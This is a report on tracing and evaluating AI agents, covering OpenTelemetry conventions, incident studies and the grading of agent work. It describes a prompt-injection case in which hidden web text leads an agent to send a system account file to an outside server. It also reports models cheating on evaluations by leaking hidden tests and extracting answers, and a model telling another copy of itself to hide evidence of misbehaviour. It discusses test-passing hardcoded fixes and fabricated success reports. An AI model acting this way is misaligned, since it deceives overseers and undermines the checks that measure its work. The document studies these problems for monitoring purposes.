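Engineers can compare runs from different programs only if the programs use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry publishes such names in its conventions for generative AI, which it shortens to GenAI. The span types in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* include creating an agent, invoking an agent, calling a model, executing a tool and retrieving documents. OpenTelemetry later added a type for a whole workflow. The span for invoking an agent has fields at four levels:

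| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Required | the operation, the AI provider |
| Required where available or applicable | the agent's name, ID and version, the conversation ID, the requested model, the type of error |
| Recommended | the model that replied, tokens read and written, tokens read from a cache, the reason the model stopped |
| Opt-in | system instructions, messages sent to the model, the model's output, definitions of the available tools |

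The conventions are still unfinished. OpenTelemetry gave every AI-specific field on these spans the status "Development". The only stable fields were the error type and the server's address and port, which are useful for any software. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026 so that they could change at their own pace. They were still in development on 21 August and had no official release. Wang writes for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for AI traffic, and advises companies to adopt the conventions but treat the field names as likely to change.

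The field names in OpenTelemetry's conventions have already changed at least once. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, according to Greptime (2026), a database company. OpenTelemetry asked existing tools to keep sending the old version by default, presumably so that people's queries would keep working. OpenClaw, an AI agent program, therefore uses the old name unless its user chooses the new one. Cloudflare's *OpenTelemetry*, a guide to the company's AI gateway, lists a third name, `gen_ai.model.provider`, although Cloudflare describes its fields as following the conventions. An engineer who wants to compare AI providers across all these programs has to search for three names.

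### Whether the trace includes the text

By default, the conventions leave out prompts and outputs, which OpenTelemetry warns are likely to contain sensitive information, including personal data. Without them, an engineer could still see that the date run took 59 seconds, used 33,100 input tokens and ended with a test run after the last edit, but the trace would not include the developer's request, the model's replies or the code it wrote.

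Products differ in how much detail their telemetry includes. Niemi's *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* describes how Elastic's security team collects telemetry from two Anthropic products. Claude Code, a coding agent, exports telemetry only if someone turns it on, and leaves out prompts and tool arguments unless someone changes two more settings. Cowork, a desktop agent that an administrator configures centrally, includes full details automatically. Cloudflare's gateway also puts prompts and replies in the spans it exports.

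Anthropic now also exports traces from the service that developers use to build on its models, a beta feature that its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) announced on 14 October. The feature covers ordinary model requests and sessions of Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs agents for its customers. Anthropic's client software produces spans on the developer's side in seven programming languages. Customers can also get spans from Anthropic's side by adding a destination in the web console.

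Spans from both the gateway and the agent can explain more than spans from only one of them. Snowflake argues that explaining why a session cost four times more than usual may require both the gateway's record of model requests and the agent's record of its tool calls. Wang makes a similar point about TrueFoundry's gateway, which records only the traffic that passes through it. If the date-fixing agent ran its tests on the developer's laptop, a gateway would have no span for them.

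### AgentSight and AgentTrace

In the date example, the evidence that the agent didn't change the tests came from the editing tool's spans. But running the tests requires a command, and a command can start a script that changes a test file without producing an `edit_file` span.

Zheng and colleagues built AgentSight to close this kind of gap. It records an agent from outside, using eBPF, a technology that lets small, safety-checked programs run inside the core of the operating system. AgentSight works like this:

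1. It attaches to the functions that the agent's software uses to encrypt and decrypt network traffic. There it copies the messages to and from the model while they are readable.
2. It records when the agent, or any program the agent has started, launches another program, opens a file or makes a network connection. It filters out events from everything else on the computer.
3. It links messages to actions, using three clues: which program started which, whether the action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's reply, and whether a file name, address or command in the reply appears again in the action.
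4. It sends the linked record to a second language model, with instructions to examine it as a security analyst would.

Zheng and colleagues measured how much AgentSight slows Claude Code on three tasks, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without. Getting to know a code repository took 3.4% longer, writing code took 4.9% longer and compiling a repository took 0.4% longer, an average of 2.9%. An agent's speed varies from run to run, and the paper doesn't report how much, so three runs are too few to measure such small differences precisely. The figures also leave out what the second model costs.

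Three case studies show what AgentSight can find. In one, hidden text on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file listing user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model rated the run as a probable attack because the agent's actions didn't fit its stated goal. In another, an agent kept repeating a web search with the same mistake. AgentSight detected unusual resource use, and the second model then identified the repeated error. In the third, six agents working on the same code sometimes delayed each other by locking files.

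These cases show that the method can work, but Zheng and colleagues don't report how often it raises false alarms or misses an attack. The looping agent also weakens the argument against simple checks, since a limit on identical failed searches would have caught it. The detailed record still helped explain what the agent was doing.

AgentTrace records an agent from inside its own program. AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, describe a Python package that wraps the agent's functions, so that each call produces one record when it starts and another when it finishes or fails. The package keeps three kinds of record:

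- Operational records contain the function the agent called, a summary of its arguments and result, and the time it took. In the date example, one would show that the second test run took 15 seconds.
- Cognitive records contain prompts, replies and any plan or reasoning the model writes out, such as a plan to use the customer's country.
- Contextual records cover exchanges with other systems, such as web services, databases and file stores. One might show the agent reading `dates.py`.

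All three kinds share a trace ID, so an engineer can find the plan that came before a particular edit. AlSayyad and colleagues say the overhead is low but report no measurements of it. They also report no experiment in which AgentTrace helped anyone find a fault or understand a run.

The cognitive records also depend on what the AI company provides. According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, omits the text of its reasoning unless the developer asks for a summary. With this model, AgentTrace could store at most a summary, and even complete reasoning may not reliably explain why the model acted.

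AgentSight and AgentTrace have different limitations. Zheng and colleagues point out that a single shell command can escape tools that work inside the agent's program, and this seems to apply to AgentTrace, which modifies Python functions and libraries. AgentSight would record the command, but it must be installed on the computer where the agent runs, so a customer whose agent runs on another company's servers may not be able to use it. AgentSight also copies the messages even when the agent's settings don't allow it to export them, which a company worried about personal data may not want.

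### Why free text is hard to group

The search method suited to wide events relies on values that recur. A shop may have a million customer numbers, but many customers make several requests, so an engineer can group requests by customer and compare the groups. People almost never write the same prompt twice. If 1,000 developers each describe a bug in their own words, grouping by prompt gives 1,000 groups of one run, each with a success rate of 0% or 100%. Comparing the values found in successful and failed runs doesn't help either, because each prompt appears only once.

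Someone therefore has to convert the text into a field with fewer values. A program or a model can classify each prompt into a category chosen in advance, such as "dates" or "payments". Alternatively, a program can cluster prompts with similar meanings, and a person can name the groups afterwards.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 runs are about dates, and 60% of these succeed, compared with 90% of the other 900. The overall success rate of 87% doesn't reveal the problem, but if every run has the right label, an engineer can find it with one query that compares success rates by label.

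Labels are often wrong, though. Suppose the classifier correctly labels 80 of the 100 date tasks but also labels 45 other tasks as date tasks, and its mistakes are unrelated to whether the run succeeded. The "dates" group then has 125 runs and a success rate of about 71%, compared with about 89% for all other runs. The measured gap is about 18 percentage points, although the real gap is 30. In a smaller sample, an engineer might dismiss the measured gap as chance.

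Choosing categories in advance also brings back the problem that wide events were supposed to solve, because a team that keeps only the labels cannot reclassify the prompts when it has a new question. Whether to record text is therefore a more important decision for agents than for an online shop, where most of the useful fields are numbers and short codes.

Some products attach labels as the data arrives. Fiddler, a company that sells AI monitoring, can score each prompt to Claude Code for safety, but only if the user has turned on prompt recording. OpenTelemetry has a standard event for the result of such a check, with a score, a label and an explanation. Honeycomb recommends attaching these results to spans so that engineers can query quality together with cost and speed. Wang stresses that OpenTelemetry only stores the result, and that a separate grader has to produce it.

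Much of an agent's trace, including tool names, durations and token counts, can be queried without conversion, as in any wide event. The order of the steps takes slightly more effort. To find out whether successful runs usually include a test after the last edit, an engineer has to write a query that compares the times of the two spans in each run. A program that compares one field at a time won't find this pattern unless somebody thinks to make it a field.

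### Request, turn or session

A request to an online shop begins when the browser sends it and ends when the reply arrives, so a team can store one wide event per request and count the good ones. An agent's unit of work is less clear. It could be a single call to the model, a turn (everything between a user's message and the agent's reply), a session with several turns, or a job that several agents share.

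Tool makers have not agreed on how much of an agent's work a single record should cover. Greptime reports that OpenTelemetry stopped recording each message as a separate event because long conversations produced so many small events that searching them was painful. OpenClaw has a field that shows whether the record of a model call covers one request or a whole turn. Anthropic's add-ins for Excel, Word and other office programs export one tree of spans per turn. Fiddler groups Claude Code's spans by session, and Honeycomb has a view that joins several traces into one workflow.

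The choice of unit can change how successful an agent appears. Suppose the date-fixing agent had stopped after its first edit without running the tests, the developer had replied that American dates were now wrong, and the agent had fixed them in a second turn. Every call to the model returned a reply without an error, so the success rate per call is 100%. Only one of the two turns produced a correct fix, so the rate per turn is 50%. The session ended with the bug fixed, so the rate per session is 100%. A company that switched from counting turns to counting sessions could report a large improvement without any change in the agent's work.

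Advocates of wide events sensibly reply that a team can record the IDs of the call, the turn and the session on every span, and choose the unit when running a query. This works for any unit that has an ID, but a task often doesn't have one. A developer may ask for two unrelated fixes in one message, or return to the same bug the next day in a new session. To count tasks, a person or program has to read the messages and decide which belong together, so the team again needs the text that the conventions leave out by default.

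## Whether richer telemetry has improved detection and diagnosis

The argument for tracing AI agents comes from ordinary software, where it can be tested against a long history of failures. If the advocates of wide events are right, resolving a serious incident should often require answering questions nobody foresaw, and engineers with richer records should do it sooner. Google's older advice implies instead that most problems come from missing or badly designed alerts.

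Much of the research on this question uses laboratory systems. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a literature survey, covers 508 studies of observability, anomaly detection and root cause analysis. Of the studies whose type of evidence was clear, only 16% used production data or a real deployment. Several of the most detailed incident studies come from Microsoft, which keeps a central database of its incidents.

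### 152 incidents at Microsoft Teams

In *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (2022), Supriyo Ghosh and three colleagues studied severe incidents in Microsoft Teams, a chat and video-call service. They used postmortems, the reports engineers write after an incident, to examine why monitoring had failed and what had delayed the repair. According to a slide summary of the same title by Satarin (2023), they excluded about 35% of incidents for lack of a complete postmortem, which left 152.

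Detection had not failed in 52% of these incidents, and the postmortem was unclear in another 11.8%. Of the remaining 55 or so, which had a known detection problem, 16 had a bug in an alert, 13 had no alert, and 13 had a fault that the telemetry did not cover. Monitoring could not have detected another seven, and the last six involved some outside effect.

The figures on diagnosis are less favourable to the advocates of wide events. A complex root cause was the main reason for a slow repair in only 7.2% of incidents, or 11 of the 152. In about 30%, engineers knew the cause but were delayed by poor documentation, manual work or slow deployment. They ended nearly 80% of the incidents without fixing any code or configuration, often by rolling back a release or changing the infrastructure, which may not require a full diagnosis.

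The 7.2% figure is probably too low, since the reason for delay was unclear in another 27.6% of cases. Even if all of those had been hard to diagnose, which is unlikely, the total would be about 35%. Better data might also have sped up diagnoses that nobody regarded as slow.

In *Towards Highly Reliable Services with AIOps*, Wang, Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft reached a conclusion more favorable to observability. They note that code bugs and failures in other services took longer to detect than other faults, and call for finer-grained observability. They add that faster diagnosis would shorten some kinds of incident, because engineers can end these quickly once they know the kind of cause. Some of the study's more specific findings rest on very few cases. For example, failures in other services caused 42% of the incidents that monitoring could not detect, or three of seven.

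### When the data existed and the alert did not

Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues (2023), in *Detection Is Better Than Cure*, studied more than 300 Microsoft services during 2022. They searched repair items, the tasks that engineers set themselves after an incident, for keywords and found 973 that concerned monitoring. They labelled 200 by hand and had GPT-3.5 label the rest. The model had been right only 72.9% of the time in a trial, so they checked 400 of its labels and left the others out. Removing 21 unclear items left 579.

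The two studies use different categories, but they match roughly:

| Problem | Teams, share of the 55 known detection failures | Over 300 services, share of 579 repairs |
|---|---|---|
| No alert for the fault | 24% | 40% |
| An alert existed but was faulty or too narrow | 29% | 29% |
| The necessary telemetry was missing | 24% | 18% |
| Monitoring could not detect it, or an outside effect | 24% | no such category |
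| Documentation, or unrelated to monitoring | no such category | 13% |

In the 40% of repairs that added an alert, the telemetry already existed. When repairs to faulty and narrow alerts are included, the company had the data but lacked the right alert in 69% of repairs. A typical correction was to lower a threshold from 10,000 server errors in 15 minutes to 5,000. Of the incidents involving alerts with the wrong logic, 41% led to outages, compared with 20% of those involving missing telemetry.

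Engineers write repair items after they know what broke, when almost any fault looks easy to alert on, so this is weaker evidence for better alerts than it appears. The kinds of alert they added give some idea of how much they could have foreseen. About 40% of the new alerts checked general health or capacity, which Google's four golden signals would have largely covered. Another 45% checked for behaviour specific to one service, and it is much less obvious that anyone should have thought of those beforehand. So unforeseen faults matter even in a sample that seems to favour monitoring.

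A store of events would not necessarily have caught these problems, since the data was already there and nobody had queried it for them. Exploration usually starts from an alert or a complaint, so it comes after detection. One group of financial services, including fraud detection, had almost no problems with missing telemetry, yet missing alerts made up over 60% of its problems.

The case for richer telemetry is stronger for diagnosis than for detection. Ganatra and colleagues found that incidents took particularly long to mitigate when telemetry or documentation was missing, which they attribute to the difficulty of working out what was wrong. Adding telemetry also requires code changes, which teams may not be able to make immediately. This supports the advice to record many fields before anyone needs them. But in many outages, a less severe alert had already gone off, and the on-call engineer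 had no guide to what it meant.

Incidents that customers reported took about 10.7 times as long to detect as those that monitors caught, and 3.75 times as long to mitigate. Some of that gap presumably exists because the faults that monitors miss are harder ones.

Monitors raised 96.7% of all incidents at these services, so the study describes exceptions. It also includes only incidents that led to a repair of the monitoring. If an alert worked but engineers then spent six hours searching for the cause, the incident might never have entered the sample. The study therefore can't show what share of incidents needed exploration.

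### Gray failure

Some faults go undetected because the system's checks don't test the part that failed. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes one at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which rents out virtual machines, or simulated computers that share a physical one. Some of these machines had lost much of their network connection, for instance because of a software bug. The program that managed them did not detect the fault before a customer complained, because it relied on regular "still alive" messages sent over a local link inside the physical computer.

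Huang and colleagues define gray failure as a state in which at least one user of a system (a person or another program) finds it unhealthy while the system's own observer finds it healthy:

| | Users notice no problem | A user notices a problem |
|---|---|---|
| The system's checks find no problem | healthy, or a hidden minor fault | gray failure |
| The system's checks find a problem | early warning or false alarm | ordinary failure, which the system can respond to |

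A fault can move through several of these states. A memory leak, which slowly uses up a computer's memory, is hidden at first. It then slows the program for users while the checks still pass, and the checks detect it only when the program crashes.

Spare equipment can make gray failure worse. Suppose a data centre has $n$ central network switches, and a web server has to contact $m$ other servers to answer one request, each through a switch picked at random. The chance that the request uses one particular switch is

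$$1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^m$$

With four switches and 20 servers, a request has a 99.7% chance of passing through any given switch, so if one switch silently drops some of its data, almost every request is exposed to the fault. If the switch stopped completely, the network would send traffic another way. Adding switches makes it more likely that at least one has such a fault.

Gray failure supports Ewaschuk's advice to alert on what users experience, and it is a reason not to rely on a component's report on itself. But a cloud provider can't measure how well its system works for every customer's program. Huang and colleagues suggest approximating this, for example with test messages between servers, but warn that too many tests can burden a system that is already degraded.

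These findings give mixed support to the advocates of wide events. A store that held only the manager's checks would have contained thousands of records of healthy machines. The useful evidence came from ordinary counters inside the virtual machines, which showed network traffic dropping soon after the trouble began. But finding the source of a gray failure often means combining the partial views of many components. Wide events are good for the kind of grouping Huang and colleagues used, in which they grouped failures of virtual disks by their position in the network and traced many to overloaded storage or to switches that had restarted.

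They also say that gray failure is behind most cloud incidents, but they base this on experience and give no count. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) shows that the problem persists. It examines 22 incidents in one production system built on language models, each with a period when the system was failing but every automated indicator stayed green. The paper selected incidents for that reason, so it can't show what share of failures are silent, though 22 in under eight weeks is a lot for one system.

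More data can also hide a fault. In one case from *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of how engineers respond to incidents, unrelated errors from other systems "drowned out" the important ones and delayed detection.

### Newer services with less suitable alerts

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services with those in its other cloud services from June 2020 to February 2024. It reports that people rather than monitors raised 38.3% of the AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of the others. The AI services also had a higher rate of false alarms (11.0% compared with 3.8%), and their incidents took about 72% longer to mitigate.

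Part of the explanation is that 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview. Many of their monitors were also adapted from ones built for other software and suited the new services poorly. Users often had to report wrong or unusable output. The teams needed to measure different things, because these monitors both missed more faults and raised more false alarms, and making them more sensitive would not have fixed both problems.

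Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 in a Microsoft service that runs AI models for customers. Automatic monitoring detected about 74% of them. Virtually every incident had an HTTP error code, and in 115 the code was 500, a general server error. Counting failed requests could in principle have revealed nearly all the incidents, so missing a quarter of them seems more a problem with alerting than with questions no one could have foreseen. Ranganathan and colleagues point to services with little traffic, where a few errors are hard to interpret, and recommend thresholds that adapt to each service.

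### What practitioners report

Niedermaier, Koetter and colleagues (2019), in *On Observability and Monitoring of Distributed Systems*, interviewed people in industry about their difficulties and good practices, and concluded that observability is becoming essential for stable services. Although interviews are a good way to learn what engineers struggle with, they measure a tool's effect poorly, because an engineer who believes that tracing shortened an outage can't observe how long the same outage would have lasted without it.

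Many teams may not have adopted the recommended practice at all. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) looked at organisations in various fields and found that telemetry was incomplete, especially where different teams owned different parts of a system. Finding root causes was still mostly manual.

DORA makes the broader claim that a comprehensive monitoring and observability solution, together with other technical practices, contributes to continuous delivery, the ability to release changes safely at any time. This does little to settle the dispute, because the claim doesn't separate monitoring from observability and is about how well teams deliver software, not how fast they find faults.

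A correlation in survey data also doesn't show that the tools caused the results. A company with skilled engineers and plenty of money may both buy good tools and release software smoothly. If the same person rates the tools and the results, general satisfaction with the job can raise both ratings. DORA also advises teams to track how many failures happened without an alert, and how long they took to detect and resolve. Those figures, from many teams, would be more useful here than the correlation.

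### Diagnosis by language models

Another approach is to give a language model the stored telemetry from a solved incident and ask it for the cause. The model can't consult colleagues or recall earlier outages, so if it gets the answer right without guessing, the telemetry probably contained the answer. A wrong answer is harder to interpret because either the telemetry or the model may have been inadequate.

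Wang and colleagues describe a related test that Microsoft ran on more than 40,000 incidents. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models received only the title and summary that someone had entered when each incident began, and had to suggest a cause and a remedy. Over 70% of the engineers who judged the suggestions rated their usefulness at three or more out of five. These models are now several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

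The models saw no telemetry, so the test didn't measure how much of the answer lay in it. But they did better on machine-reported incidents, which Wang and colleagues attribute to repetition. This suggests that a fair number of incidents resemble earlier ones, and for those a saved query or a good guide may work as well as open-ended exploration. *PRAXIS* (2025) instead combines observability data with analysis of the program itself, which makes sense if telemetry alone often doesn't identify the cause.

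### A trial that could settle the question

For detecting faults, the incident studies support better alerts more strongly than richer telemetry. For diagnosis, they tend to support richer telemetry, though the Teams figures suggest that difficult diagnosis explains only a minority of slow repairs. All of this evidence is indirect, because none of the studies compares teams before and after they adopted wide events.

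A company with many teams could run a proper comparison by giving teams an event store in random order. Teams still waiting would spend the same number of hours improving their alerts, because otherwise any benefit might come simply from paying more attention to monitoring. For each incident, researchers would measure the time from the first harm to users until detection, from detection until someone named the correct cause, and from then until the harm ended. Reviewers who didn't know which tools a team had would also judge whether an existing chart or alert could have answered the question that led to the cause.

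A company with 300 severe incidents would have too few for this comparison. At the rate in the Teams study, a complex cause would be the main reason for delay in only about 22 of them, or 11 in each group if they split evenly. The study would need several companies, or the researchers could replay old incidents. In a replay, engineers who had never seen the incident would look for its cause, half with the full events and half with only the metrics and alerts derived from those events. Many engineers could attempt the same incident, but they would lack the pressure and the colleagues of a real one.

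Outsiders could start on part of this work without any company's permission. *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (Pope and Sillito, 2026) draws on 477 public incident reports from Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, covering 2015 to 2024. The study examined the repairs that followed, but other researchers could use the same reports to classify how engineers noticed each fault and what questions they had to ask to explain it.

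## Whether a trace shows that AI-performed work succeeded

Engineers can study a fault only once someone knows it happened. A payment record usually shows whether the payment succeeded, because the card company accepts or refuses the charge and the shop stores the answer in a field. Anyone can then count the accepted charges. An agent run has no such field, and it usually ends without an error whether its answer is right or wrong.

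Steinder and Franke (2026) write in *Towards an Agent Operating System* that "HTTP 200 is not correctness evidence". The effect of a mistake may also appear late, as when an agent reads an outdated note at step 3 and fails at step 18. Steinder and Franke warn against relying on the agent's own report of the result, because agents under pressure can fabricate reports of success. A grader therefore has to judge the result, and it can be a test, a person or another model.

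### A date fix that passes every test

In the date-parsing run, 23 of 24 tests passed after the agent's first edit and all 24 after its second. The test that failed at first checks that 07/04/2026 means 4 July for an American customer. Suppose the agent had made it pass by adding a line that returns 4 July whenever the text is exactly 07/04/2026, regardless of the customer's country. All 24 tests would still pass, but a British customer who entered 07/04/2026 would get 4 July instead of 7 April. An American who entered 03/04/2026 would get 3 April instead of 4 March, although the code handled that date correctly before the agent started.

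The trace could have the same twelve steps, with two edits to `dates.py` and every test passing after the second. The two runs differ in the text of the second edit, which OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out by default. If the team recorded that text, a reviewer could spot the line in seconds. A 25th test with a different American date would also catch it. Someone would have to add either check, because the original run included neither.

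### Tests that reject good code and accept bad code

AI companies have relied heavily on tests to grade AI-written code. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a set of 500 problems taken from real repairs to open-source Python programs. A model receives the code and a description of the fault, writes a change, and succeeds if the change passes hidden tests.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a function called `get_annotation`, so a working repair that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests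 checked for features beyond those in the description. For example, one description covered a single repair to a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.

OpenAI chose to audit problems that models often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. It is about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, and there may be more among those OpenAI did not audit. That minimum is well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research organisation, had earlier been confident about.

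OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that engineers judged 249 of the set's 731 public problems, or 34.1%, to be broken. Some had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. The best models were passing 80.3% of the problems. If only 65.9% were sound, a model with that score must have passed broken problems making up at least 14.4% of the set, and those passes are hard to interpret.

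A change can also pass reasonable tests and still be unwanted. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source program, to review 296 pull requests (proposed changes to the program) written by AI. Of these, 265 had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

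The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used that figure as the standard, so a model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower under the maintainers' review than under the tests. The maintainers rejected some changes for style, and others because they broke other code or did not solve the problem.

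The agents had no chance to revise their work after a review, as a human developer usually would. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap may be out of date. An earlier, smaller METR comparison used 18 harder tasks, one model and METR's own staff as reviewers.

METR found that the tests had wrongly rejected good changes on only one of the 27 problems it checked. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, which counted problems whose tests could reject a correct solution. METR checked whether particular rejected changes were correct, and a flawed test can also reject changes that are wrong.

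### Three time horizons from the same attempts

METR also estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June, METR (2026) published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, based on the same set of attempts:

| Treatment of attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
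|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR uses "cheating" to mean exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it does not consider any of the three figures robust.

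Each rule has a problem. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The largest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the smallest, although all three are based on the same model behaviour.

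This case is also a good reason to keep traces. Without evidence of how the model worked, METR could not have separated the cheating attempts from the others and would have had only the third figure.

### Right results by improper routes

*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) points out that agents operating a computer are usually graded only on the machine's final state. An agent that enters the correct expense total after reading a colleague's private file would therefore pass. *OSWorld-Pro* instead has a model judge every step, deciding which part of the task the step serves, whether that part is possible at that point, and whether the agent makes progress on it.

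Whether a model's route to a solution is improper can depend on what the work is for. OpenAI's audit describes 31 problems that GPT-5.2 solved although the company considered them almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the program under repair, had added that option around version 4.1. A developer who needed the repair would have no reason to object to the use of remembered release notes, but the leaked answer would undermine a measurement of how well the model solves new problems.

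The trace was useful here because it included the model's reasoning. With only the final code, OpenAI could have suspected a leak but would have had much less evidence. A trace can mislead if the agent can tamper with it. METR reports that the incidents OpenAI shared with it included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. Steinder and Franke recommend audit records that the agent can't modify.

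### Research that ran to completion

An agent can do nearly every step of a project competently and still fail at the project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

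The agents searched the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. A count of successful tool calls would have looked excellent, but the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent had tried a few ways of detecting a change in data, found that they failed, and concluded that no such method would work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

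Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers had already answered the same questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. Expert verdicts on research are also unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Such disagreement matters most for borderline papers, and these two were far from borderline. Both also exceeded the conference's page limit, which a simple automatic check would have caught.

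The agents disclosed the poor result. One reported that its paper was finished but still below its own standard for acceptance. So an agent's final report can be informative, though nobody can know in advance whether a particular report will be.

The agents also had AI reviewers. Their own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, but a more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited the outside tool's assessment in their final reports. Kirgis and colleagues cannot say whether the stricter reviewers would have recognised a good paper, because neither paper was good.

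### How often model graders agree with people

Having experts grade every run is too expensive, so companies and researchers often use a language model as the judge. The model receives the task, grading instructions, and the output or the trace, and returns a verdict. Researchers check its reliability by comparing its verdicts with people's.

The plain rate of agreement can mislead. If a judge and a person each pass 90% of runs at random, they will agree on 82% of them by luck. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa,

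$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than luck, as in this example.

*AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared how model judges and experts rated runs by web-browsing agents. For every judge, at least 30% of the runs it marked as successful had failed according to the experts. Fixed rules instead rejected some successful runs over differences that didn't matter.

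More recent studies report closer agreement. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave the judge written notes on what each task required and found a kappa between 0.84 and 0.92, although counting ambiguous cases as agreement raised these figures. *iPrefBench* (2026) checked 100 runs by phone agents and found that the judge and a person agreed on 95.7% of individual grading criteria, with a kappa of 0.89. Stronger models and clearer instructions probably help, but these studies don't prove that judges have improved, because they used different tasks and measures from *AgentRewardBench*.

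The human graders in these comparisons also disagree with each other. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students labelled 931 runs, and pairs who labelled the same run agreed 88.4% of the time on whether it had succeeded. *iPrefBench* assigned only one person to each run, so it can't measure how often two people would agree. For *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), three people graded 117 traces on several criteria. On one part of the set, kappa between the judge and the people ranged from 0.64 to 0.86 depending on the criterion, so a single figure for a judge's reliability can hide large differences between criteria.

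The choice of judge also matters. *iOSWorld* (2026) had several models score the same 128 runs. Agreement was 0.74 to 0.90 for most pairs of judges, but only 0.53 to 0.74 between GPT-5.4 and the others. Switching judges could therefore change a company's measured success rate even if its agents stayed the same.

How much to trust a verdict also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good runs and wrongly passes 10% of bad ones:

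| Runs that are really good | Runs the judge passes | Share of passed runs that are good | Share of failed runs that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 50% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 90% | 82% | 99% | 50% |

With a weak agent, half of the apparent successes are failures. Nearly all of a strong agent's apparent successes are real, but half of its apparent failures are good runs that the judge mislabeled. An engineer who compared the strong agent's apparent successes with its apparent failures would be comparing good runs with a mix of good and bad ones.

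If people have graded enough runs to measure the judge's error rates, a team can correct the overall success rate:

$$\text{true share of good runs} = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

Here $q$ is the share of runs the judge passes, $s$ is the share of good runs it passes, and $f$ is the share of bad runs it passes. In the last row, (0.82 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) gives 0.9 again. The correction fixes the overall rate but does not identify which verdicts were wrong, so it helps a manager who wants a success rate more than an engineer who wants to study the successful runs.

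### Verdicts that take weeks

Some evidence about a run arrives only after people start using the result. A customer's complaint that a parcel arrived a month late might reveal a wrong date in the shop. By then the change has passed its tests, gone through any review and become part of the program.

Companies often treat merging as a sign of success because somebody has accepted the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows how the meaning of that sign can change. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they merged. The company reached that target in the tenth month. The share of pull requests that it labelled as AI-written rose from almost none to about 90%, while the share that it merged stayed about the same.

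Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the work, so a merge at the end of the study often meant that fewer people had looked at the code. These declines may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, found a lower rate of human review for AI-written changes than for others, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor.

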